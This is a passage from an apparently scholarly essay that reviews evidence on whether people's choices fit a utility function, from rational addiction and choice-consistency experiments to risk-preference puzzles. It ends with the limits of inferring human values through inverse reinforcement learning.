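It does make some predictions, for example that a tax will affect harmful addictions less than beneficial ones like music. Becker and Murphy (1988) developed the idea much further in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. In their model, a smoker's utility at any moment depends on how much they smoke now (c), what else they consume, and a stock (S) that represents the lasting effects of past smoking. In the simplest version, the stock changes at the rate

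dS/dt = c − δS,

where δ is how fast the effects fade. To use some made-up numbers, if the effects fade by 20% a day and the stock is 50, it loses 10 a day. Smoking 10 cigarettes a day would keep it constant.

A larger stock makes a smoker worse off overall, but it also makes the next cigarette more attractive. A rational smoker considers both effects. The "full price" of a cigarette is its shop price plus the value of the future harm it does. A person is potentially addicted if smoking more now leads them to smoke more later. This happens when a larger stock increases the appeal of smoking by more than it increases the full price. It is more likely for people who care little about the future, because they give less weight to the harm.

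If the effect is strong enough, people whose stock is above a certain level smoke more and more, at least for a while, and people below it gradually stop. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke only a little, and they argue that strong addictions end abruptly. The smoker's desire for cigarettes changes a great deal, but the utility function stays the same.

### Are people addicted to milk?

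If cigarettes will be more expensive next year, a rational smoker should cut down now, because smoking now will make it harder to go without them then. Someone who never thought ahead would wait until the price went up. In 1994, Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman tested this with cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985. They found that sales were lower when the following year's price was higher, and many later studies found the same.

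Auld and Grootendorst tried the same kind of test on ordinary foods in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (2004). Milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive. Using simulated data, they showed that the test tends to give this result for any product whose sales change slowly from year to year. If milk sales drift downwards, next year's sales will resemble this year's, even though nobody is planning their milk-drinking. The test can also give a false result if prices respond even slightly to sales.

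So a positive result for cigarettes is weak evidence that smokers are rational addicts, though they may still be. Economists have since proposed a different statistical method that doesn't make milk look addictive, which suggests that the problem was more with the test than with the theory.

Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), found other problems with the cigarette studies. Of 160 increases in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996, states had enacted only eight at least a year in advance, so smokers would have had to guess the rest. The result also did not hold when they used taxes in place of prices and allowed each state its own trend. Higher taxes next year then went with more smoking this year.

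They therefore looked at the months after a state had passed a tax increase but before it took effect. Sales figures could mislead, because people might stock up on cigarettes before the price rises. So they used birth records from 1989 to 1996, which include how much each mother smoked. Women smoked less once the increase had been announced, even though cigarettes still cost the same. Pregnant women and new mothers may not be typical smokers, but this is much better evidence that some smokers think ahead.

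But thinking ahead doesn't require consistent preferences over time. Gruber and Köszegi also modelled smokers who give extra weight to the present, like Ruth, who plans a run at eight in the morning but sits down at six. These smokers want to quit later but change their minds when the time comes. They too smoke less when they learn of a future tax, and Gruber and Köszegi couldn't tell from their data which model was right.

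The two models have very different implications for whether a cigarette tax helps smokers. If smoking is part of a consistent lifelong plan, there is no reason to tax it for the smoker's own sake. If smokers keep failing to carry out their own plans, a tax may help them, and Gruber and Köszegi estimate that the best tax would be at least a dollar a packet higher. They prefer this second model partly because of evidence that cigarette sales alone would not have provided. Many smokers say they want to quit but don't manage to, and some look for ways to stop themselves from smoking.

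## How consistent are people's choices when they are tested?

Sales data for cigarettes or milk combine the choices of many people whose circumstances nobody fully observes. In an experiment, researchers can set the prices, define the options, and collect dozens of choices from one person in a single sitting, which leaves little time for tastes to change.

### Choosing points on a line

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 choices each. In each round, participants picked a place on a straight line on a graph, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it drew one of the 25 rounds and paid participants 25 cents for each point that counted in that round.

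For example, a line might run from 80 points in blue to 40 points in red. A cautious person could put 26.7 points in each account and get that amount whichever one the computer picked. A bolder person could put all 80 in blue and risk getting nothing. On this line, a person gives up two blue points for each red one, so we can test the choices with GARP, as we did with Ruth's pears and plums.

The participants' CCEI scores averaged 0.881. Of the participants, 22.8% never violated GARP, and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a cut-off suggested by the economist Hal Varian. For comparison, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 participants who picked a place at random on every line. The simulated participants averaged 0.659, and only about 5% of them scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants. So most people weren't choosing at random, but more than three quarters of the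 real participants contradicted themselves at least once in 25 choices.

Younger, richer and better educated people scored a little higher. Choi and colleagues also compared households with similar incomes, education and occupations, and found that a household had 15% to 19% more wealth if the person who handled its finances scored one standard deviation higher. Allowing for income in earlier years made little difference. The main estimate comes from only 517 households and is imprecise, but it suggests that the score measures something that matters outside the experiment. Choi and colleagues think it measures skill at making decisions. A person can have that skill without having a single utility function behind all their decisions, so the wealth result doesn't settle whether people have one.

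A person can also get a high score by following a simple rule. Someone who always puts everything in the blue account never violates GARP, because their choices maximise the number of blue points. But on many of the lines blue is the more expensive account, and choosing red would have given them more points with the same chance of winning. To catch this kind of mistake, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a copy in which the colours were swapped. The colours made no difference to anyone's prospects, so a sensible person's choices should be consistent with the copy. The average score for the combined choices was only 0.733.

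If consistency is a lasting trait, people who score well on a test of it should score well when they retake it. In Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, 148 people made hypothetical choices about sharing money with their best friend, then took the whole test again. The reliability of their CCEI scores was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on how the screen displayed the choices. A reliability of 1 would mean that the scores reflected only lasting differences between people. For the 97 people who came back about five months later, reliability was 0.51. Seven other datasets, including the Dutch one, gave similar or worse results.

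Nitsch and colleagues think this is mostly because people differ so little. Nearly everyone was fairly consistent, and the average score predicted a person's next score about twice as well as their own previous score did. This makes the CCEI a poor way to sort people into rational and irrational, but it supports the idea that most people's choices come close to fitting some utility function, at least within one task.

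### Which utility function?

The CCEI tests whether a person's choices fit any utility function over the points in the two accounts. Expected utility also requires that a point be worth the same in either account and that the person treat the accounts as equally likely to pay, so it rules out always choosing blue.

In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018) reanalysed the Dutch experiment and two similar ones, with 3,724 participants in all. For each person, they calculated the smallest distortion of the even odds that would make all their choices maximise expected utility, assuming the person dislikes risk. Only five people's choices needed no distortion. The average Dutch participant would have had to treat one account as about 2.3 times as likely to pay out as the other in at least one round.

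In the three experiments, 795 people never violated GARP and so had a perfect CCEI, but their distances from expected utility varied about as much as everyone else's. One of them split the points almost equally between the accounts on every line, as a very cautious person would. The small differences between the accounts didn't follow the prices as expected utility requires, and explaining them would require distorting the odds by a factor of about three. Echenique and colleagues accept that these differences might just be slips of the hand. Their measure depends on the worst distortion, so small slips can make a cautious person look very irrational.

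In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested which of the axioms people violate. Each participant made 50 choices about how to divide money among three equally likely accounts. On a CCEI-type scale, 63.1% of participants scored above 0.95 for consistency with some utility function. Only 28.0% scored above 0.95 for consistency with a utility function that never prefers a clearly worse gamble, such as one with smaller prizes for the same chances. For expected utility, which adds the independence axiom, 16.1% scored above 0.95.

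Violations of axioms other than independence therefore accounted for most of the departure from expected utility, and this was true of 85.1% of participants individually. Since Allais, economists have mostly responded to violations of expected utility by dropping independence and keeping the other axioms. If Dembo and colleagues are right, the resulting theories address only the smaller part of the departure.

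Every participant who violated GARP in their experiment contradicted themselves directly on at least one pair of options, not only through longer cycles like Ruth's run, night in and party. People with a stable but circular ranking should have chosen the same way each time they faced the same comparison. So the violations look more like slips, or choices between options they had never really ranked.

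In a famous thought experiment, Daniel Ellsberg suggested that people prefer to bet on known chances, even when no single set of beliefs about the unknown ones could justify this. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) found that 154 people who knew the chance of only one of three accounts chose about as consistently as people who knew all three chances. Again, nobody fitted expected utility perfectly, and 28.6% scored above 0.9 for it. This rose to 50.0% when each person was scored on whichever of two looser models fitted them better, one of which allows for a dislike of unknown odds. Some people fitted one model better and some the other, so even if most people have something like a utility function, it may not have the same form for everyone.

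Whether people really violate independence is also less clear than it used to be. In a simpler test related to Allais's draw, people first choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and most take the $3,000. They then choose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, and many switch to the larger prize. The second choice divides both chances by four, so under expected utility nobody should switch.

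In 2024, Christina McGranaghan and others argued that random error could produce this pattern. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference between the options' expected utilities by four. People should therefore make more mistakes in the second choice, which would move the group towards a 50–50 split even if nobody's preferences violate independence. They instead asked 900 people what amounts would make the options in each pair equally good, and found no systematic violation. But *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) shows that this method can also mislead, because the amounts people name can be higher on average for one pair than for the other even if their departures from expected utility are equally likely to go in either direction. Some of the switching is probably random error, but we don't yet know how much.

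### Small gambles and large ones

A person whose choices in one experiment fit expected utility perfectly may still not have a believable utility function over their wealth. The economist Matthew Rabin showed this in 2000 by working out what refusing small bets implies about larger ones. For example, Ruth might turn down a coin toss in which she would lose $100 or win $110, however much money she had.

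If she maximises expected utility, the $110 she might win must add no more utility than the $100 she might lose takes away. If an extra dollar also never becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer, its value when she is $110 richer is at most 100/110, or 10/11, of its value when she is $100 poorer. These two levels of wealth are $210 apart, and she would refuse the bet at any level of wealth, so the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least one eleventh every time she gains $210 and rise by at least one tenth every time she loses $210.

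These changes add up quickly. Let the value of a dollar to Ruth now be 1. The first $210 she wins is worth at most 210 to her, the next $210 at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. Even if this continues for ever, the total is at most 210 × 11 = 2,310, so no prize can be worth more than that. The first $210 she loses is worth at least 210 to her, the next $210 at least 210 × 1.1, and so on. After eight steps she has lost $1,680, which is worth at least 2,400 to her. So Ruth should refuse to risk $1,680 on the toss of a coin, even for a billion dollars. Rabin's tighter calculation reduced the $1,680 to $1,000.

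Almost nobody would refuse that, though many people would refuse the first bet. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano objected that there is no evidence people would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. But Rabin also gave examples that assume people refuse it only below a certain level of wealth. If someone would refuse to risk $100 to win $105 whenever they had less than $350,000, then with $340,000 they should refuse to risk $4,000 to win $635,670.

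The usual response is that people care about gains and losses, not only about how much money they end up with. This explains why Ruth refuses the small bet without implying that she would refuse the large one. But the utility she gets from a given bank balance then depends on what she had before. We can still write down a utility function if we include her starting point in the description of each outcome, although it is harder to believe that she would endorse caring about this when planning her life.

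People regularly turn down small bets, and the Dutch participants were also cautious with sums of at most €25, so noise doesn't explain these refusals. The calculation is therefore good evidence against expected utility over total wealth, but not against every utility function. As Choi and colleagues point out, GARP doesn't require expected utility.

### The same person in different settings

If a person has one set of values, it should show up in more than one kind of choice. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared how consistent the same people were in an experiment and in the supermarket. They used records of the meat and vegetables that 1,055 regular customers of a chain in southern China bought over 24 months. They invited these customers to make 22 choices between accounts, much like those in the Dutch experiment.

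The average CCEI scores were almost the same, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But individuals' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated, so a person's consistency in the experiment did not predict their consistency in the supermarket.

One possible explanation is that the supermarket score is very noisy. To check this, Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending shares between rounds of the experiment or months of shopping, and compared the shuffled choices with the real ones. The real choices were clearly more consistent for 77% of people in the experiment, but for only 23% in the supermarket. A shopper may buy more meat for a festival or because a relative is staying, which can look inconsistent if we only see prices and quantities. The same shoppers' supermarket scores in different years also correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19, so the score is unlikely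 to predict anything else.

In one session, another 302 customers divided money between two risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. Their consistency scores in the three tasks correlated with one another at 0.25 to 0.41. So there may be a modest general tendency to choose consistently, although some people may have paid more attention throughout the session.

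But consistency scores don't measure whether a person wants the same things in each setting. Ruth could be perfectly consistent within each of two tasks while following a different utility function in each. Researchers have studied this most closely for attitudes to risk, because they have many ways to measure those attitudes.

Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave 198 students four standard tests:

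- Collect as many of 100 boxes as you like, at €0.50 a box, knowing that one of them hides a bomb that destroys all your earnings.
- Choose between a gamble on €15 or €5 and a series of sure amounts.
- Choose between a safer and a riskier gamble ten times, as the odds of the higher prize improve.
- Pick one of six options, from a sure €9 to a coin toss between €24 and nothing.

Researchers worked out which utility functions of a standard type would fit each student's choice in each test. When they compared a student's results on two tests, the results matched less than half the time. The rate was about the same in simulations that drew each answer at random from the choices students had made in that test.

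The term "risk elicitation puzzle" comes from an earlier experiment where 1,507 people took six tests of risk preference. The proportion who looked like risk-seekers ranged from none in one test to 79% in another. People who took more risks in one test tended to do so in another, but the correlations were only between 0.06 and 0.34. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 358 measures of risk preference with data from 579,114 people and also found that different measures agreed poorly.

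Some of this disagreement must be measurement error. Bagaïni and colleagues put the reliability of tests based on gambles and similar tasks at 0.25, compared with 0.61 for asking people how willing they are to take risks. Two tests that each have a reliability of 0.25 should correlate at no more than about 0.25, even if they measure exactly the same thing. Perez, Hollard and colleagues found in *How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in a Popular Risk-Aversion Task?* (2019) that error in the ten-gamble test makes its relation to other things look about half as strong as it is. When Bokern, Linde and colleagues corrected for error in a sample of 4,282 Dutch people in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (2023), the correlations got stronger.

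The low correlations are therefore compatible with a stable attitude to risk that the tests measure badly. Poor measurement less easily explains why the same people are nearly all cautious in one test and mostly bold in another. Random error can change how people rank relative to each other, but it shouldn't move almost everyone in the same direction.

Holzmeister and Stefan also asked the students how risky they thought their choices were, and the answers matched the actual risks surprisingly well. The students apparently knew that they were taking more risk in some tests than in others, so Holzmeister and Stefan argue that we shouldn't be quick to call them inconsistent. Perhaps collecting boxes is exciting in a way that filling in a list isn't. If so, the students' choices could be rational, but their choices in all four tests wouldn't follow from a single utility function for money.

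### Choosing and pricing

Noise around a utility function should mostly average out when we ask more people or ask them more often. If a change in the question reliably moves the answers one way, more answers will only make the shift clearer.

In a 1971 study, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between pairs of bets, and also to put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other a small chance of a large one. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

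In a version by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, the safer bet had a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The long shot had an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. On average, each bet would win about $3.85. Suppose Ruth chooses the safer bet, but says she would sell it for $4 and wouldn't sell the long shot for less than $6. If we take all her answers at face value, no utility function fits them, because she prefers the long shot to $5, $5 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot.

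Grether and Plott suspected that psychologists had found the effect because their participants had little reason to think carefully. In 1979 they reported experiments designed to rule out this explanation and many others. When the money was hypothetical, people who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time. With real money, this rose to 70%. The opposite reversal, in which people chose the long shot but put a higher price on the safer bet, was much less common. Random mistakes would have to go mostly in one direction to produce this difference.

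In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman looked for the cause by adding choices between each bet and a sure amount of money. In about two thirds of the reversals they analysed, people had set a higher price on the long shot than the sure amount they would choose over it. Only about a tenth involved circular choices. People probably overprice the long shot because naming a price in dollars makes them focus more on the dollar prizes, such as the $16, than they do when choosing.

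Preference reversals rule out the simple view that Ruth has one ranking and reports it, with some random error, whichever way we ask. It could still be that her choices reveal her utility function and she is just bad at setting prices, which would fit the low rate of circular choices. But we would need a reason to trust her choices over her prices. It isn't enough that her choices are more consistent with each other, because her prices might also be consistent with each other, since any list of prices puts the bets in order.

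### Prices that start from a random number

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued in 2003 that the prices people are willing to pay can be orderly even when their starting point is arbitrary. They showed 55 business students products such as a cordless keyboard and bottles of wine. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it.

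Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a computer trackball, and more for a better wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness".

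They found a similar pattern when they paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise through headphones, which has no familiar market price. They first asked one group whether they would listen for 10 cents, and another group whether they would listen for 50 cents. The 50-cent group then demanded more money. Both groups sensibly asked for more to listen for longer.

If this is right, it limits what we can learn from a high CCEI. Each student's offers could closely fit a utility function, but the function would depend partly on a number that has nothing to do with keyboards. A test that only compares a person's answers with each other can't detect this, because the number shifts all the answers together. We would have to ask the same person again after giving them a different number, or compare groups with different numbers, as this experiment did.

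But later experiments have found much weaker effects. Bergman, Ellingsen and others found a clear effect with consumer goods in Sweden in 2010, but Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found little in 2012 with goods and lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller difference that wasn't statistically significant. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof found no effect in 2020 when people could see that the starting price for a bottle of wine was random. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found a moderate average effect, well below that of the original experiments.

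If a random number could triple what people will pay for the keyboard, it would be hard to say that they had a value for it before anyone asked. If the number usually moves their offers by a small amount, they may have a rough range in mind, with the number affecting only where in that range their offer falls. The later experiments favour the second interpretation, at least for ordinary goods. They provide less evidence about experiences that people have never had to price.

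### Risky choices without risk

People tend to overvalue small chances of a prize and undervalue large chances. For example, they might value a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average payout of $2.50, and a 90% chance at less than its average payout of $22.50. Many economists explain this as people giving small probabilities too much weight, and treat that weighting as part of a person's preferences. Ryan Oprea's "Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity" (2024) tested whether the pattern has anything to do with risk.

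Oprea described each lottery as 100 boxes, some containing $25 and the rest nothing. In the ordinary version, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was in it. In the other version, which he called a "mirror", the person got one hundredth of the total in the boxes. If ten boxes held $25 each, the mirror paid $2.50 with no risk.

A person who understands this and likes money should value that mirror at $2.50, whatever their attitude to risk. But people overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued those with many, often by about as much as with lotteries. The people who did this most with mirrors also tended to do it most with lotteries. Oprea found a similar match between mirrors and lotteries for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. He concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of working out what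 a complicated option is worth.

In a 2025 comment, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and others argued that many participants hadn't understood the mirrors. About three quarters had got at least one comprehension question wrong. The typical participant who got them all right valued the mirrors correctly, but still showed the usual pattern with lotteries. If the other participants thought the mirrors were lotteries, that would explain why they treated the two alike.

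Oprea replied that the pattern still appeared in the average valuations of people who had made no such errors. His critics answered that averages are misleading here. Answers for a mirror worth $2.50 can be too high by much more than they can be too low, and the reverse is true for a mirror worth $22.50. A few careless answers are therefore enough to create the pattern in the average, even if most people get the value right. This seems a good reason to look at the typical person instead, which favours the critics.

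The experiment still shows that people can produce the classic pattern when there is no risk. We therefore can't assume that someone who overvalues a lottery ticket has an unusual utility function or wants to give small chances extra weight. They may have misread the question or miscalculated. To separate these explanations, we could use mirrors that nobody could mistake for a lottery but that are just as hard to add up. If people who clearly understood them still made the usual errors, Oprea's explanation would look much stronger. If the errors disappeared, the pattern in lotteries would be more likely to reflect how people feel about risk.

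## Can a person's values be inferred from behaviour that contains mistakes?

If someone offers too much for a lottery ticket because they miscalculated, the offer is a poor guide to what they want. To learn people's values from their choices, we need to know which choices are mistakes. But a mistake is a choice that serves a person's values badly, so we seem to need to know the values first.

### One act, many explanations

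A similar problem comes up even when nobody has made a mistake. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one pair of hidden cards would give Bob a better hand. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the better cards win. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence to mean that he has the better hand. Her call makes sense either way, although the two desires are opposites here.

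If we knew what Alice believed, we could work out what she wanted, and the other way round. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of professional tennis players. The researchers assumed that the players wanted only to win, and inferred from their serves what they believed about their chances with each kind of serve. Economists often work in the other direction, assuming that people's beliefs are accurate and inferring their preferences.

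Without some such assumption, there are far too many unknowns. Suppose a person faces ten kinds of situation, with two options in each. Their behaviour gives us ten numbers, one for how often they take the first option in each situation. Rawat and Rust count 211 numbers that we would need to describe the person's preferences, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much they discount the future.

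In computer science, inferring the preferences behind behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible, and a reward function sets the reward for each action in each situation. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed inferring the reward function from behaviour instead. Most methods assume that people choose the best option, or that they choose it with some random error. These methods can work well. Researchers used 110 million trips on Google Maps to infer how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

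Even if a person is perfectly rational, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Haoyang Cao and others proved in 2021 that we can often identify the right one, up to a constant, by watching the person in two sufficiently different environments. But this works only if we know how the person chooses actions based on their values.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what we can infer if we don't know this. They assume that we know the person's full policy, π, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. A planner, p, is the procedure, including all the person's biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

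Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π from every reward function, including R.

So if we assume nothing about the planner, even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour leaves every set of values possible. The planner in the proof is absurd, but we can't refute it by watching the person, because a planner determines what they would do with any set of values, and we only see what they do with the values they have.

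Suppose Sam buys cigarettes whenever he can. A friend might say that he enjoys smoking but cares more about his health, and that he gives in to his cravings. Armstrong and Mindermann's method also produces three much cruder explanations, which they call degenerate.

| Account | What Sam values | How he acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect pursuit | Buying cigarettes is worth 1, anything else 0 | He always does what is worth most |
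| Perfect avoidance | Buying cigarettes is worth −1, anything else 0 | He always does what is worth least |
| Indifference | Everything is worth 0 | He would buy cigarettes whatever he valued |

The reward function for perfect pursuit is the utility function that Shah's recipe would give Sam. Reversing both the values and the planner turns perfect pursuit into perfect avoidance, and we can do the same to any other account. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the reversed account predicts the same behaviour as the original. If the friend is right about Sam, another account fits Sam's behaviour equally well, in which he hates his health and everything else the friend thinks he values but acts as if he valued them.

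This matters if we want to help Sam. The regret of a course of action is how much less reward it brings than the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and others. It implies that whatever we do, there is some reward function for which our regret is at least half of the worst possible regret.

We can see why by reversing the values again. Let M be the worst possible regret, and take a reward function for which the best and worst courses differ by M. Whatever we do falls short of the best by some amount x. If Sam's values are really the opposite, the worst course becomes the best, and we fall short of it by M − x. Either x or M − x must be at least M/2. When there are only two options, we can keep the regret to M/2 by tossing a coin, but we can't guarantee less.

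This bound covers every reward function, however far-fetched. Sam's friends know a good deal about people that the theorem leaves out, so the bound doesn't imply that they are likely to harm him.

### Why the simplest account may be wrong

Scientists always have more than one theory that fits their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle, Occam's razor, doesn't rule out the idea that Sam hates everything he pursues. They measure how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

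Suppose a program specifies a planner and reward function that fit Sam's behaviour. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function gives a program for his policy, so no account that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. But we can also turn a program for the policy into any of the degenerate accounts by adding a few lines. For perfect pursuit, we add "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then choose the highest". The degenerate accounts are therefore about as simple as any account that fits could be. Reversing the friend's account also adds little complexity, only a couple of minus signs.

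Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for programming languages in which the extra steps are short. They call such a language "reasonable", but deciding how short the steps must be is a matter of judgement. Someone could invent a language in which the friend's account of Sam is the single symbol 0 and every other account is extremely long. In ordinary languages, finding the largest number in a list takes only a few lines, so the assumption seems safe.

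They conjecture that the account we would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with informal arguments rather than a proof. A good account of Sam must specify how strong each of his biases is, for example how far an irrelevant number raises his offer for a bottle of wine. It must also define what counts as a bias, which people disagree about. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices in Allais's draw were rational, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

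In other words, the friend's account contains a lot of information that we couldn't get from the policy alone. That seems plausible, but the result about reversal doesn't depend on it. Even if the friend's account were the simplest of all, its opposite would be almost as simple. People who use simplicity to assign probabilities usually halve a theory's probability for each extra binary digit in its program, so a few minus signs could make some difference. But which account needs the minus signs depends on how we write the program, and that choice isn't evidence about Sam.

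Other measures of simplicity do no better. If we measure only the reward function, indifference is the simplest account, because no reward function is simpler than one that gives everything 0. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three accounts in the table, but not combinations of them. We could use one account for some of Sam's situations and another for the rest, and adjust the split until the planner and the reward function were equally complex.

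The same problem affects the tests of habit. If a rat stops pressing a lever once it has eaten its fill, we conclude that it was pressing for the food. An indifferent planner also fits this behaviour, as long as its policy is to press when hungry and not when full. We reject that explanation because we assume, with good reason, that a full rat values food less, but we didn't learn this from how often the rat pressed the lever.

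### Which assumptions could help?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as acting reasonably, which we can't derive from behaviour alone. Even the weak assumption that people generally serve their own values better than they would by acting at random lets us reject perfect avoidance and indifference. But it doesn't rule out perfect pursuit, which holds that Sam never makes a mistake. To reject perfect pursuit, we have to say what kinds of mistakes he makes.

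One approach is to assume particular biases. In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman developed methods for inferring a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and the kind of discounting that Ainslie describes.

For example, suppose Ruth discounts on Ainslie's curve, with the same delays and impatience as before. In the morning, the curve divides the value of the run by 14.5 and that of the sofa by 10, so her plan to run implies that the run is worth more than 1.45 times as much to her as the sofa. At six, it divides only the value of the run, by 5.5, so sitting down implies that the run is worth less than 5.5 times as much. We can conclude that she values the run more, even if she never goes.

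But we could have assumed a different bias that also fits what Ruth does. Perhaps people like to make flattering plans that they don't much want to carry out. Ruth's plan would then be no evidence that she values running, and her evenings on the sofa would suggest that she prefers it to running.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and others tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, this work relied on one of two assumptions. The first was that the planner is close to rational, so the program starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. The second was that we already know what some people value, so the program can learn how they turn those values into actions. Both seem reasonable for simple tasks. If we pay people to find their way through a maze, we can be fairly sure what they are trying to do, but it is harder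 to find a group of smokers whose values we already know.

We could also look inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine two programs that Alice might be running at the poker table. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The second estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both call in this hand, but Alice seems to want money if she is running the first and to want Bob to win if she is running the second. Knowing which program she runs is therefore useful evidence, but the theorems ignore it because they deal only with what a person does. However, we understand the programs partly because their variables have helpful names. A brain has no such labels, so we would need another way to tell which of its signals represent a chance of winning.

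Finally, we can state our normative assumptions openly, so that Sam can at least dispute them. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. It would be useful to find out what these are, but we can't just ask people to identify their own mistakes, because their answers may depend on trivial things like the order of the questions.

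### How much do small errors matter?

No model of how people plan will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that for the most common models, a slightly wrong planner is not guaranteed to lead to only slightly wrong values. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies in the same order.

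Some wrong assumptions about a person's mistakes are harmless. Suppose we correctly assume that Ruth chooses with random error, but we are wrong about how much error there is. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that we will still infer a reward function that ranks all policies correctly.

Errors about discounting can be much worse. If our estimate of a person's discount rate is even slightly wrong, we can't be sure that the reward function we infer is within a distance of 0.5 of the true one, and two reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated.

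For example, suppose we think Ruth values a reward tomorrow at 0.95 times the same reward today. We could then add to her reward function a gain of 950,000 for arriving at a party and a loss of 1,000,000 for leaving it the next day. At 0.95 the two cancel exactly, so we still predict all her behaviour correctly. But if her true figure is 0.96, the loss counts as 960,000 today. Someone who used our reward function with the correct figure would think that going to a party leaves her 10,000 worse off overall, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about what a person's actions lead to.

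Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny difference in behaviour can produce a large difference in the inferred values. If Ruth goes running on 50.1% of evenings, a model with random error implies that she slightly prefers running, but if she goes on 49.9%, it implies that she slightly prefers not to. Their measure of difference leaves out the overall strength of her preferences, so it treats these two preferences as completely different even though she barely cares either way.

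These are worst cases, and nobody would propose that Ruth incurs a penalty of a million for leaving a party. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting which reward functions we consider may avoid some of the bad results. I think that is right, but the limit is another assumption about what people value, and it has to be loose enough to include Ruth's actual values.

Some mistakes are temporary, because people learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer a person's preferences while the person is still learning to act well. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

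A bias in how people perceive their own experiences may never fade. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that some of these biases can't be detected from a person's choices alone. Suppose Ruth is deciding between two cafés. Her visits to the first are good 80% of the time, and her visits to the second 40%. But she recognises a good visit as good only 90% of the time, and she mistakes a bad visit for a good one 30% of the time. So she experiences the first café as good on 0.9 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 78% of visits, and the second on 54%. If she learns from experience in a standard way, she will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose cafés really are good 78% and 54% of the time, so we can't tell whether she is biased however long we watch her choose.

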